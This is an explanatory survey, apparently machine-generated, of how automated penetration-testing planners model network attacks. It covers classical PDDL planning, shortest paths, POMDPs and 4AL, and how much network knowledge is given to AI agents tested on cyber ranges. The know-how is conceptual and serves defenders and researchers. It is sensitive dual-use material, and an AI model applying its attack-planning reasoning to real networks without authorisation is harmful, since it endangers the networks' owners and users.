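# Full and Partial Network Knowledge in Planning Models and Capability Tests of AI Intrusion

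## What can an attacker know about a network before attacking it?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that the system's owner commissions to find weaknesses before an intruder does. It takes skilled people and a lot of time. Since the late 1990s researchers have worked on programs that plan such attacks, and more recently they have used AI systems built on language models. Whoever builds or tests an automated attacker has to decide what information it starts with. It might have a complete map of the network and a list of everything each machine runs, or it might have one address and need to find out the rest. This choice determines what kind of planning problem the program has to solve and affects how well an AI system scores on a test.

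### How a penetration test proceeds

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The testers agree the rules with management, then scan the target and compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to use those weaknesses. Control of one machine often lets them reach others that they could not reach from outside, so they return to discovery and scan from that machine before attacking again.

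Each machine in the network is a host. The topology consists of the hosts and which other hosts each one can reach, and a network map is a drawing of the topology. A host's configuration is its operating system and other software, their versions and patches, and any protections. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can use to affect a system's security, and an exploit as the software, data or commands that take advantage of one. It also points out that penetration testers use basically the same tools and methods as unauthorised intruders, so a model of the tester can also serve as a model of the intruder.

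A small invented network illustrates these terms. W is a web server and the only host reachable from the internet. An attacker can reach F, a file server, and P, a print server, from W. The attacker can then reach the target, a database server called D, from either F or P.

```
                 F
               /   \
internet --- W       D
               \   /
                 P
```

### The attack as a planning problem

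Automated planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding courses of action that lead to a goal. In its models, a state describes the whole situation at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, the facts it changes. In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to the goal.

For the four-host network, a state records the links, the configuration of every host, and which hosts the attacker controls. The model treats the internet as one more host, which the attacker controls from the start. The attacker's goal is to control D. If every host has a usable weakness, the two shortest plans are to take W, then either F or P, then D.

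*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes a model of this kind that the security company Core Security has used commercially since 2010. Its basic step is the exploit action, an attempt to gain control of a host through a particular vulnerability. Hoffmann's example has three preconditions: the attacker controls a source host, the source connects to the target, and the target runs a particular service on a particular edition, version and service pack (a bundle of updates) of Windows. The effects are that the attacker controls the target and some time has passed. Other exploit actions in the model differ only in the configuration they require and the time they take.

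A sensing action, such as a scan, is treated as revealing information without changing the target, although this is slightly idealised because Scarfone and colleagues warn that some scans can crash older systems. Hoffmann gives the example of an action that detects a host's operating system but returns one label for two older versions of Windows and another for two service packs of Windows XP. His example exploit needs a specific one of those service packs, so an attacker who receives the XP label still does not know whether the exploit will work and may have to try it to find out.

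An attacker that knows everything at the start has no use for sensing actions, and a fixed sequence of exploits is enough. Otherwise, a good plan has to depend on what the attacker learns along the way. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) represent the attacker's uncertainty as probabilities over the possible states, while contingent planning uses only the set of possible states, without probabilities.

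Attack graphs are related to these models but older. Hoffmann traces them to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. Like planning models, they break an attack into small steps with preconditions and postconditions. Many are meant to give a security officer an overview of all the attacks those steps allow, whereas a planner may stop after finding one. For the four-host network, such a graph would show both the route through F and the route through P. Researchers sometimes use the term for the list of possible steps and sometimes for the whole space of situations those steps can produce. Researchers often build the graphs on the assumption that an attacker never loses what it has gained, which keeps them manageable. Attack trees are a similar method in which a person writes down the known ways to reach a goal and the computer works out costs and probabilities. They cannot reveal a combination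 of steps that nobody foresaw. Attack graphs can, but both methods leave out the attacker's uncertainty about the network.

### What "full knowledge" contains

An attacker with full knowledge of a network knows its topology, the configuration of each host, and which vulnerabilities are present. An attacker can also have only part of this knowledge, such as knowing the topology but not the configurations or vulnerabilities, or knowing that a host is vulnerable but not that the route to it passes through another host. Testers also use different methods to learn each of the three.

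Testers learn the topology through network discovery. Listening to traffic shows which hosts communicate with each other and how often, but misses any host that sends nothing. Sending packets and seeing which hosts answer is quicker, but misses hosts that are switched off or behind a firewall. An outsider scanning the four-host network would find only W.

To learn a host's configuration, testers scan its ports, the numbered channels on which its services listen. They can guess the operating system from which ports are open and the form of the replies, and many services send their name and version when a connection opens. Scarfone and colleagues caution that these methods can fail, because firewalls block some probes and administrators can change the name and version a service sends.

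To find vulnerabilities, a scanner matches the software it has identified against a database of known flaws and lists the candidates. Scarfone and colleagues say these results have high false positive rates. Only a successful exploit confirms that a flaw is there.

The last two kinds of knowledge, what a host runs and which exploits work on it, are distinct in practice because no attacker gets a complete description of a host. A complete description ought to settle which exploits work, and in Hoffmann's models it does. He assumes that the configuration alone determines the outcome of every exploit. He calls this a harmless simplification, though he grants that some exploits also depend on which processes happen to be running or on details beyond any reasonable model. Core Security keeps statistics on how often each exploit works against hosts with a given observed configuration. If the observed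 configuration determined the outcome, each of those figures would be zero or one, and there would be little point in collecting them. Most failed attempts against an apparently vulnerable host probably result from differences between what a scan reports about the host and what the exploit requires.

Hoffmann lists the known network map and the known host configurations as separate assumptions of the commercial model, and considers both unrealistic for an outside attacker. The assumption about configurations fails even for the company's own tool, which runs with the owner's permission. The tool has the network map, but users maintain their own machines and nobody can keep track of them all. The tool therefore scans the network first and passes the most plausible configuration for each host to the planner, which plans as if that configuration were correct.

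Modellers tend to give the attacker the map and leave only the configurations uncertain because this greatly reduces the number of possibilities. Suppose the attacker of the small network knows that there are four hosts but knows none of the links. The internet might reach any of the four, and each host might reach any of the other three, which makes 16 possible links and 2^16 = 65,536 possible maps. If each host runs one of three configurations, there are 3^4 = 81 ways to fill in each map, and about 5.3 million combinations of map and configurations. Knowing the correct map leaves only 81. Hoffmann recommends assuming a known map for much the same reason, since probabilities over whole topologies are hard to specify and reason with. The map is not necessarily the most valuable information for an attacker, though, because the configurations determine whether any exploit works.

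### White-box, grey-box and black-box tests

Security professionals classify penetration tests by how much the tester knows beforehand. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), which covers companies that handle payment cards, the client provides no information before a black-box test. The client may provide full details of the network and applications for a white-box test, and partial details for a grey-box test. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* requires only "explicit and substantial knowledge", not complete knowledge. Black-box testers seldom start with no information at all. Scarfone and colleagues would give testers who play an outsider the target's addresses or address ranges, and leave them to collect the rest from public sources and scans.

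These labels indicate how much information a tester has, but not what it covers. A grey-box tester might have the network map without the configurations, or a list of vulnerable hosts without the map. In the four-host network, the tester with the map would know that two routes lead to D but would have to discover which is open. The tester with the list might know that P has one flaw and D has another, but would still have to find the way in. Both tests are grey-box, but comparing their results would be a poor way to compare the testers' skill.

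Professionals also disagree about which kind of test is better. The PCI Security Standards Council prefers white-box and grey-box tests because they give more accurate and comprehensive results. It sees very little value in black-box tests for its purposes, since they may take more time and money. Scarfone and colleagues advise a team that will test from both outside and inside to start outside, because testers who started inside would learn about the architecture and configurations, "an advantage that would reduce the validity of the test" from outside. These positions mostly stop conflicting once the purpose of the test is clear. A company that wants a list of its defects should tell the testers whatever speeds up the search, but a test of how far an outsider would get has to withhold what an outsider would not have. Tests that simulate an insider fall between these two, and for them Scarfone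 and colleagues recommend giving the testers the information that a person in that position would normally have, usually that of an ordinary employee.

### AI agents and cyber ranges

The same choice arises when the attacker is an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. The agent runs a scan, reads the output, decides what to try, and continues until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. Researchers usually test it in a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack exercises. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for instance, includes ten cyber ranges that run in software containers and imitate the networks of real organisations.

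*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight ranges with a total of 156 internal hosts. Of these, 113 are decoys that are not on any intended attack path, and some ranges add defensive software or a simulated defender who reacts to noisy scans. The agent shows that it controls a host by leaving a marker file there, which a separate program checks. The people who build a range know everything about it, so the agent lacks only the information they chose to withhold.

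Liu and colleagues run their tests on these ranges at three information levels, which differ in what the agent is given about the target before it starts. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the address of the entry point. The middle level adds the internal topology, and the highest adds specific vulnerabilities or other weaknesses, such as where to find leaked passwords. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar levels, but its highest adds the services on the target hosts, their known vulnerabilities and the passwords the attack requires, all at once. Neither study has a level that adds only configuration, so neither can separate the value of knowing what a host runs from the value of knowing its weaknesses.

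The best of the four models that Jiang and colleagues tested completed 15.4% of the attacks when given the least information, 20.1% when given the topology and 55.7% when given all the information. The information advantage is the difference between the score with a given piece of information and the score without it. A reader who saw only the 55.7% would overrate what this agent can do against an unfamiliar network. Seeing only the 15.4% could lead a reader to underrate the agent, because some real attackers start with inside knowledge from a stolen document or a former employee.

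Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, reviewed earlier research on automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Most studies let the program see the full state of the network, although several of the available simulators can hide parts of it. A program trained with full visibility gains nothing from a scan, so training does not reward it for learning when to run one.

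## How is an attack planned when the whole network is known?

Classical planning suits an attacker who starts with the full map and every host's configuration. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) gives the usual definition. A problem consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function γ that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that starts in s₀ and ends in a goal state. Sarraute writes each state s as the set of facts that are true in it. The attacker can use an action a if s contains all of its preconditions, and the new state is

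γ(s, a) = (s − facts that a deletes) ∪ facts that a adds.

Every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the attacker acts. The planner can therefore work out every later state before the attack begins, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough.

### From a malicious employee to software exploits

Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005), in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, brought network attacks into this branch of AI. They modelled a malicious employee called Bob who wants to read a secret document on his organisation's web server. The model contained four hosts, a firewall, Bob, a gullible colleague and a system administrator. It also included the office's rooms, doors and keys, so Bob could combine software attacks with deceiving people or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The model had 56 kinds of action.

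They ran Metric-FF, a planner written by Hoffmann, on this model, changed a line or two to block the attack it found, and ran it again. The planner found seven different attacks by Bob before it found none. When they made the administrator a second malicious insider, it found two more. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and each took between 0.67 and 4.77 seconds to find. Metric-FF starts with a quick search that can miss solutions, and falls back on a slower, exhaustive one. If the exhaustive search finds nothing, the model contains no attack.

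Boddy and colleagues found it difficult to choose how detailed the actions in their model should be. Very broad actions produce two-step plans, such as taking over the server and then reading the document, which are of little use to an administrator. If the actions are as small as single network packets, the plans fill up with irrelevant detail, and even minor changes to the network require a lot of rework. The researchers chose a level in between. The security experts who reviewed the model approved of the detail but thought the example was too small to count as a real network. They estimated that a realistic model would be about ten times larger, with plans at least twice as long.

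Large problems are difficult for Metric-FF because it creates a concrete action for every combination of people, hosts, files and so on. One of Boddy's actions had nine blanks to fill, which would produce 3^9 = 19,683 concrete actions with three candidates for each blank. Splitting it into two actions with five and six blanks reduces the number to 3^5 + 3^6 = 972. Even with such splitting, a version of the problem with 231 objects produced nearly 200,000 concrete actions and took 157 seconds, largely because the computer ran out of memory. A version with 172 objects took under seven seconds.

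### An exploit written in PDDL

Boddy and colleagues wrote their model in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which many planners can read. In PDDL, a domain file defines the kinds of objects, facts and actions, and a problem file describes one situation and the goal.

Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, used the same language for a model they had built at Core Security and first presented at a workshop in 2010. Their attacker is an outsider who breaks in through flaws in software, and the model has no doors or gullible colleagues. An exploit action in this style looks roughly like this, with invented names:

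```
(:action exploit-v
  :parameters   (?s - host  ?t - host)
  :precondition (and (controlled ?s)
                     (connected ?s ?t)
                     (runs ?t service-x)
                     (has-version ?t version-y))
  :effect       (and (controlled ?t)
                     (increase (time) 10)))
```

The blanks ?s and ?t stand for the source and target hosts, and the last line adds 10 units of time to the attack. For the four-host network, the problem file would list the five links and the configurations of W, F, P and D. It would also state that the attacker controls the internet at the start and that the goal is to control D.

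The real actions are longer. Half of the object types in the Core Security model describe operating systems, because a plan that overlooks one requirement of an exploit will fail on a real network. Each exploit also needs a separate action for every operating system it works on. In March 2010 the company's testing tool, Core Impact, had about 700 exploits. Almost 300 of them could attack another host over the network, and these became about 1,800 actions.

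A conversion program writes the exploits into the domain file and the tool's record of the target network into the problem file. The planner looks for a plan with a short total running time, using average times from the company's own tests. The tool then carries out the plan. In one sample plan, the attacker takes control of five hosts in a row to reach a target deep inside a network. Five of the plan's 19 steps are exploits, and the rest establish that one host can connect to another or record that the attacker now controls a host.

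PDDL remains common in this field. *CVE2AP* (2026) notes that most approaches still assume people write the attack models by hand, and it uses language models to generate them from written descriptions of vulnerabilities.

### How large a network the planner could handle

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues wanted to know whether this would work on networks of a realistic size. Programs that built complete attack graphs had mostly been limited to networks of fewer than 20 hosts, because the graph grows exponentially with the number of hosts and actions. A planner instead explores only the parts that seem useful for reaching the goal.

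Tests of two planners, Metric-FF and SGPlan, ran on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. SGPlan splits a problem into parts and solves each with a modified Metric-FF. It planned an attack on a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. Running time and memory use both grew faster than the number of machines. The depth of the attack had much less effect on them. With up to 20 intermediate hosts between the attacker and the target, the plans grew to more than 60 steps, but memory use stayed constant and running time rose slowly. Doubling the number of actions from 720 to 1,440 increased running time by 163% for Metric-FF and 124% for SGPlan. Metric-FF took under six seconds to plan an attack whose goal was to take control of 100 machines in a network of 200.

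These results show that planning itself is fast enough for a medium-sized network, but they come from simulated networks with only four types of machine, and real networks are more varied. The times also leave out the time spent finding out what each machine runs, because the testing tool gathered that information before the planner started.

Core Security's commercial version runs a variant of Metric-FF. Security teams use its plans mainly to see where to look for problems. Hoffmann, who advised the company, said in a 2015 talk that he had heard its customers liked the feature so much that the company was reluctant to spend money improving it.

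### Hoffmann's five assumptions

Hoffmann lists five simplifying assumptions behind the Core Security model:

1. Known topology. The attacker knows which hosts exist and which can reach which.
2. Known configurations. The attacker knows what every host runs.
3. Static network. No action changes the links or the configurations.
4. Gains never lost. Once the attacker controls a host, it keeps control.
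5. One hop per action. Each exploit uses control of one host to gain control of another host connected to it.

Hoffmann is much less worried about the last three assumptions than about assuming that the topology and configurations are known. An intruder might change a setting on a host to make another exploit work, which the assumption of a static network rules out. He thinks this is not typical, and a modeller can represent it by treating one machine with different settings or access rights as several hosts.

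It is also reasonable to assume that an attacker keeps what it gains, since passwords and access rights rarely disappear during an attack. The assumption excludes some real events, such as a failed exploit that crashes its target. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues criticised an earlier attack-graph project for this reason, and wrote that their own approach did not need it. PDDL lets an action delete facts, but Hoffmann points out that none of the exploit actions in the Core Security model deletes anything, so the assumption holds in that model after all.

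### Why one target makes it a shortest-path problem

Under all five assumptions, the planning problem is much simpler than its PDDL description suggests. The links and configurations never change, so a program can check those preconditions once, before planning, and discard every exploit that cannot work. Each remaining exploit then requires only control of the source host, and its only effect besides adding its cost is to give control of the target host. It can therefore be drawn as an arrow from source to target, labeled with its cost.

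In any plan that ends with control of D, the last exploit starts from a host the attacker already controls. The attacker gained that host through an earlier exploit, and so on back to the internet. This chain of exploits is a complete plan, because no exploit needs control of two hosts at once. Any other step only adds to the cost. The lowest-cost plan is therefore a shortest path from the internet to D, meaning a chain of arrows with the lowest total cost.

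Suppose that in the four-host network, taking W from the internet requires 10 units of effort. From W, taking F requires 10 and taking P requires 20. Taking D requires 30 from F but only 10 from P, perhaps because a firewall between F and D blocks the quicker exploit.

```
                 10  F  30
                   /   \
internet --10--- W       D
                   \   /
                 20  P  10
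```

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, always continues from the unprocessed host with the lowest total cost so far. It reaches W at a cost of 10, then F at 20 and P at 30. The route to D through F costs 10 + 10 + 30 = 50, and the route through P costs 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, so the best plan is to take W, P and D. An attacker who always chose the lowest-cost exploit next would take F before P, for a total cost of 50.

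The shortest-path method needs much less computation than a general planner because it processes each host only once. In a network of n hosts, a general planner might have to consider any of the 2^n possible sets of controlled hosts.

Planning is harder with several targets because their routes can share hosts. If the attacker wants both F and D, the best separate plans cost 20 and 40, but a single plan can cover both at a cost of 50 because W's cost is counted only once. Finding the lowest-cost combined plan is called the Steiner tree problem. It stays manageable for a fixed number of targets but is NP-hard when the number can grow, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

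Core Security used a planner even though most tests have a single target. Hoffmann explains that adopting an existing planner was quicker and cheaper than writing a new program. The planner can also handle several targets, more complicated actions and requests for several different plans.

However, the planner does not always find the optimal plan. When Sarraute gave Metric-FF a small problem about breaking into a safe, it returned a two-action plan that cost $75,000, although a three-action plan would have cost $20,000. Hoffmann thinks exact optimality matters less in attack planning because the values being minimized are so rough. Core Security calculates each value by combining an exploit's running time and its past success rate.

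### Where the known configurations come from

In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) describe two drawbacks of scanning first and then planning on the most plausible result, as the commercial tool does. The scans take a lot of time and network traffic, and still leave some uncertainty. The topology is less of a problem because it changes rarely and the owner can easily record the changes.

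The scanning takes a lot of work because it has to finish before anyone knows which results the plan will need. Sarraute and colleagues give an example with two exploits against the same machine, each of which relies on a different port. An attacker trying one of them needs to scan only one port, but scanning done in advance has to cover both. On a large network with hundreds of exploits, this requires a great many scans. Even in the four-host network, the tool has to scan F, although the best plan never touches it.

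An outsider could not do all of this scanning, because they can reach only W and cannot scan D before taking F or P. Someone with inside access has to supply the configurations, which is easy for the owner and usually impossible for an intruder. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) therefore classes the Core Security model as white-box testing.

Planning on the most plausible configuration also hides how uncertain that configuration was. Suppose the scan of P is wrong and the exploit against it fails. The attacker has spent 30 and controls only W. Going on through F adds 40, for a total of 70, whereas an attacker who had known about P from the start would have spent 50. The plan doesn't cover this case, so the planner has to run again with corrected information. Sarraute and colleagues proposed using a POMDP instead, so that the attacker could choose its scans during the attack and account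 for failures.

### Is this attacker too well informed?

Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, object that complete knowledge makes the attacker far too optimistic. A classical plan may have a much lower cost than a real attack, and may depend on vulnerabilities that a real attacker would be unlikely to find. In the four-host network, the plan with a cost of 40 includes no scans and depends on knowing, before taking either F or P, that D has a lower attack cost from P. A real intruder at W would have good reason to choose F, which has a lower cost to take than P, and the attack would then cost at least 50 plus the cost of scanning.

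The model leaves out the risk of detection as well as time and effort. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) points out that a defender can detect attackers by their attempts to explore the network. A planner that starts with the map doesn't need to explore, so its plan can look stealthier than any attack by a real outsider.

The main reply is that the plan is for the defender, who knows much of the network and wants to find dangerous combinations of weaknesses before someone else does. Assuming a fully informed attacker is useful for this purpose because missing information cannot lower the cost of an attack. If the model's configurations and costs are correct, no attacker limited to the same exploits can reach the target at a lower cost than the lowest-cost plan, even with lucky guesses. If a fully informed attacker has no plan, a less informed one has none either. Hoffmann warns against treating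 this as proof that a network is safe, because the model covers only known weaknesses and describes them only roughly.

A defender can also change the model and plan again, as Boddy and colleagues did with Bob. In the four-host network, fixing the weakness in P raises the minimum cost of an attack from 40 to 50. Blocking only the exploit from F to D changes nothing, because the attacker was already going to use P. Fixing W stops every attack. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) automates this kind of comparison for a defender with a limited budget. Its program looks for the set of fixes that leaves the attacker's best response with the lowest chance of success. The program builds most of the network model from a vulnerability scan and a public database, and the user enters only the topology by hand. Each exploit has a probability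 of success, partly because the person building the model, like the attacker, often lacks complete knowledge of the configurations.

The reply works well for a defender asking whether a dangerous route exists, but less well for one deciding which of many routes to close first. According to Hoffmann, people at Core Security said that the ideal tool would point out the same attacks that a real attacker would try. A fully informed planner can send the security team to a route that outsiders are unlikely to find, while a route that is easier to discover stays open because the planner rated it slightly worse.

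## How does a probabilistic model represent an attacker who is unsure what the machines run?

To find the attacks a real intruder would try, a planner has to account for what the intruder does not know. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) does this by giving the attacker a probability for every configuration a host might have. The work was first presented at a 2011 workshop, and the same researchers extended it in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012). In both papers, the attacker knows the topology and firewall rules and is unsure only about what the hosts run.

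### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP describes an attacker who has to act without seeing the state directly. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, such as the possible replies to a scan. Four more parts complete the definition:

- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a changes state s into state s′.
- Z(s′, a, o) is the probability that the attacker observes o when action a has led to state s′.
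- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, which is negative if the action costs more than it gains.
- b₀ is the initial belief, which gives every state a probability before the attack begins.

After taking action a and observing o, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to replace the current belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all states s and gives the probability of s′ after the action but before the attacker looks at the result. Multiplying by Z raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, warn against leaving out the sum, a mistake they made in an earlier version of their algorithm. Leaving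 it out does no harm after a scan, which doesn't change the state, but it gives wrong beliefs after an exploit that may have changed the state.

A small example from the workshop paper shows how the update works. The attacker knows that a host runs one of two versions of Windows. On either version, a certain port may be closed, open without the service the exploit needs, open with a safe version of the service, or open with a vulnerable one. The attacker starts by giving each of these eight states a probability of 1/8.

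| Action and observation | Chance of this observation | States left | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system scan points to the second version | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Port scan finds the port open | 3/4 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Port scan finds the port closed | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Exploit for the first version fails | 7/8 | 7 | 1/7 |
| Exploit for the first version succeeds | 1/8 | 1 (host controlled) | 1 |

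A failed exploit gives the attacker information, just as a scan does. Here the failed exploit rules out one state, while either result of the port scan rules out at least two.

The attacker does not need to remember the whole history of scans and attempts, because the current belief contains everything in that history that matters for choosing the next action. A solution to a POMDP is therefore a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief. The value of a belief, V(b), is the total reward that the attacker can expect from that point on under the best policy:

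V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the average immediate reward of action a under belief b, and b′ is the belief that follows from observing o. A scan always has a negative immediate reward, but it can still be the best action if what the attacker learns from it increases later rewards by more than this immediate loss.

### Hosts, scans and exploits in the model

Earlier work at Core Security gave each exploit a probability of success. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann instead made the machines' configuration part of the state and the attacker uncertain about it. The configuration alone determines the outcome of every action in their model, so T and Z contain only zeros and ones, and all the probabilities that matter are in the initial belief.

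For each host, a state records whether the attacker controls it, can reach it or cannot reach it yet. If the attacker does not control the host, the state also records its operating system, its relevant programs and whether anything has crashed. The description can omit exact version numbers as long as it determines which known vulnerabilities the host has and how it would respond to a scan. The firewall rules and the links between hosts never change, so they are part of the actions rather than the states. If a firewall blocks a port, the attacker cannot use that port for a scan or an exploit until it controls a host on the other side.

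Sarraute and colleagues define the reward for each step in three parts. A successful exploit adds the value of the host. Every scan or exploit also carries one penalty for the time it takes and another for the risk of detection. They keep these penalties separate because a quick exploit may still be easy to notice. The model treats detection only as a penalty, so no defender ever interrupts the attack.

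The attacker can also give up, which gives no reward and ends the attack. Without this option, an attacker facing hosts with no usable weakness would have to keep taking penalties for hopeless attempts. The option also keeps attacks short. Each host gives its reward only once and every action carries a penalty, so eventually no further attempt is worthwhile and the attacker gives up.

### An initial belief based on software updates

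Companies that take security seriously repeat their penetration tests, often about once a month. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann start from the results of the last test, which they assume were completely correct, and estimate what users have changed since then. In their simplest version, each program may keep its current version, move to the next one or jump to the latest one on any given day, with a fixed probability for each. This is a Markov chain. If the vector v₀ holds the probabilities of the versions at the last test and the matrix U holds the daily probabilities of change, then the probabilities after n days are

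vₙ = Uⁿ v₀.

For example, suppose a user has a 4.5% chance each day of switching on a protection, and never switches it off. If the protection was off at the last test, the chance that it is still off after 30 days is 0.955³⁰, or about 25%.

The later paper also accounts for programs that need particular versions of other programs, so its initial belief contains no impossible combinations. Both papers treat updates on different hosts as independent, since individual users maintain their own machines.

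As more time passes since the last test, uncertainty first grows and then shrinks. The probability spreads over more and more versions at first, but eventually most of it collects on the latest ones. The researchers found that the time needed to solve the POMDP also rose and then fell.

### When should the attacker stop?

Sarraute and colleagues work through a case with one target host and two exploits, called A and B here. The exploits attack different programs, and each program listens on its own port. Both exploits fail if a certain protection is switched on.

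Each of the two programs may be absent, present but safe, or present and vulnerable. The protection is either on or off, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Two more states, one for a host the attacker controls and one for an attacker who has given up, bring the total to 20. The attacker has five actions: the two exploits, a scan of either port, and giving up. Taking the host gives a reward of 100, and each scan or exploit subtracts 10.

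At the last test, 30 days earlier, both programs were vulnerable and the protection was off. Under the update model, the probability that the protection is now on is more than 70%. Suppose the attacker scans the port for A and finds it open. The chance that B would work is about 20%, so trying B is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the attacker tries A first and it fails, the chance for B drops to about 5%. Trying B is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, less than the 0 for giving up, so the attacker stops. It would do better to look for an attack that the protection does not block.

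An example with 100 hosts, all with the port for A open, illustrates the drop. The protection is off on 25 of them, where each program has an 80% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the other. Exploit A then works on 20 hosts, B works on 20, and both work on 16. If A fails, the attacker's host must be one of the remaining 80. Of those, 75 have the protection on, and B works on only 4, or 5%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the published ones.

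Now suppose that the scan had found the port for A closed. Exploit A is useless in that case, but the closed port reveals nothing about the protection, because the model treats the programs and the protection as independent. The chance for B is still about 20%, and B is worth trying. A sensible policy therefore looks like this:

```
scan the port for A
  |
  |-- closed: try B           (chance about 20%, value 10)
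  |
  |-- open:   try A
                |-- works: the attacker controls the host
                |-- fails: give up
                           (B: chance about 5%, value -5)
```

No fixed sequence of actions can do the same, because it has to include B or leave it out before the attacker has seen the results. A classical planner could run again after A fails, but this requires a guess about which part of the assumed configuration was wrong. The planner would still recommend B if the guess was that A's program is safe, and would stop only if the guess was that the protection made A fail.

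### Scanning only where it helps

The workshop paper describes a policy for a host with four possible exploits, two of which use the same port. The attacker starts by scanning only that port. If it is open, the attacker tries the Windows exploit without checking the operating system, because the host probably runs Windows and a check wouldn't be worth the effort. If the exploit fails, the attacker tries the Linux exploit on the same port before scanning another port.

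Scanning a port can be worthwhile when two exploits use it. Suppose that a scan and an exploit each have a cost of 10, and that the attacker would otherwise try both exploits. If the port is closed, the scan saves two useless attempts, for a net gain of 10. If the port is open, the scan adds 10 to the total cost and saves nothing. The scan therefore lowers the expected cost if the port is more likely to be closed than open. If only one exploit used the port, the scan could never save more than its own cost, so it would need some other benefit. In the example with A and B, the benefit is that the attacker can tell a missing program from an active protection.

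Current tools use the same reasoning. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a testing program that attaches a probability to each item in its model of the target. The program keeps observing while the expected value of doing so is higher than that of trying an exploit. The same rule stops it from reporting a weakness as exploitable while its belief is still very uncertain.

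### Why large networks are too much for a POMDP

Any configuration of one host can occur with any configuration of another, so |M| hosts with |C| possible configurations each have |C|^|M| combinations. If each host in the four-host network had the 18 configurations from the example, there would be 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations. Ten such hosts would have about 3.6 trillion, and real hosts have far more than 18 possible configurations each.

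Because the hosts are independent in this model, the attacker could store a separate belief for each one, which takes only 4 × 18 = 72 numbers for the small network. Planning is still hard, because the best action on one host depends on the attacker's prospects on the others. For instance, P may not be worth much effort if F looks easy. Sarraute and colleagues mention methods that use such structure but had not tried them. Their program listed every state and passed the list to SARSOP, a solver that approximates V using a selection of beliefs.

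In the workshop experiments, the solver ran out of memory while reading the file for eight machines. Each machine had only three possibilities, but the file contained 6,562 states and took up 71 MB. Running time grew exponentially with the number of machines, and generally with the number of exploits too. The solver did much better on an attack from one machine on a single target. If the last test was no more than 20 days old, the solver could handle 50 exploits with no sign of reaching a limit.

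A faster computer would do little to change this. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard even for a limited number of steps, and therefore at least as hard as the NP-hard problem of planning for many targets at once. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the POMDP as a promising and more accurate model of a real attacker, but describes its poor scaling as a critical issue.

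### Splitting the attack into single hosts

Sarraute and colleagues dealt with the problem by solving a POMDP for only one host at a time and combining the results. Their method, called 4AL, relies on the way companies usually build networks. Hosts tend to form subnetworks in which every host can reach every other, with firewalls filtering the traffic between subnetworks. The method has four levels:

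1. **The whole network.** The program looks for subnetworks that an attacker has to pass through to get any further, and divides the network at those points. It starts with the parts furthest from the attacker and works backwards. The value of attacking a distant part becomes a bonus for taking the subnetwork in front of it.
2. **Parts with several routes.** Where an attacker has a choice of routes, the program lists all the routes to each valuable subnetwork and picks the best one.
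3. **One subnetwork.** The program considers each host as the one to attack first through the firewall. From there the attacker can reach the other hosts directly.
4. **One host.** The solver works out a POMDP for the host, with a higher reward if the host leads to others. The program saves the result in case it needs the same calculation again.

Dividing the network at the first level loses nothing. The second and third levels may miss better attacks, because they commit the attacker to one route and one entry host. They never overestimate how good an attack is, provided that the solutions for single hosts do not.

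In the four-host network, the first level divides the network at W, and the second compares the routes to D through F and through P. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of taking P and a 50% chance of taking F, independently, and can always take D from either. Ignoring costs, the program chooses P and calculates a 60% chance of success. An attacker who tried F whenever P failed would succeed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. The method adapts fully within each host but leaves out this fallback, even though adapting to failure is one of the main reasons to use a POMDP.

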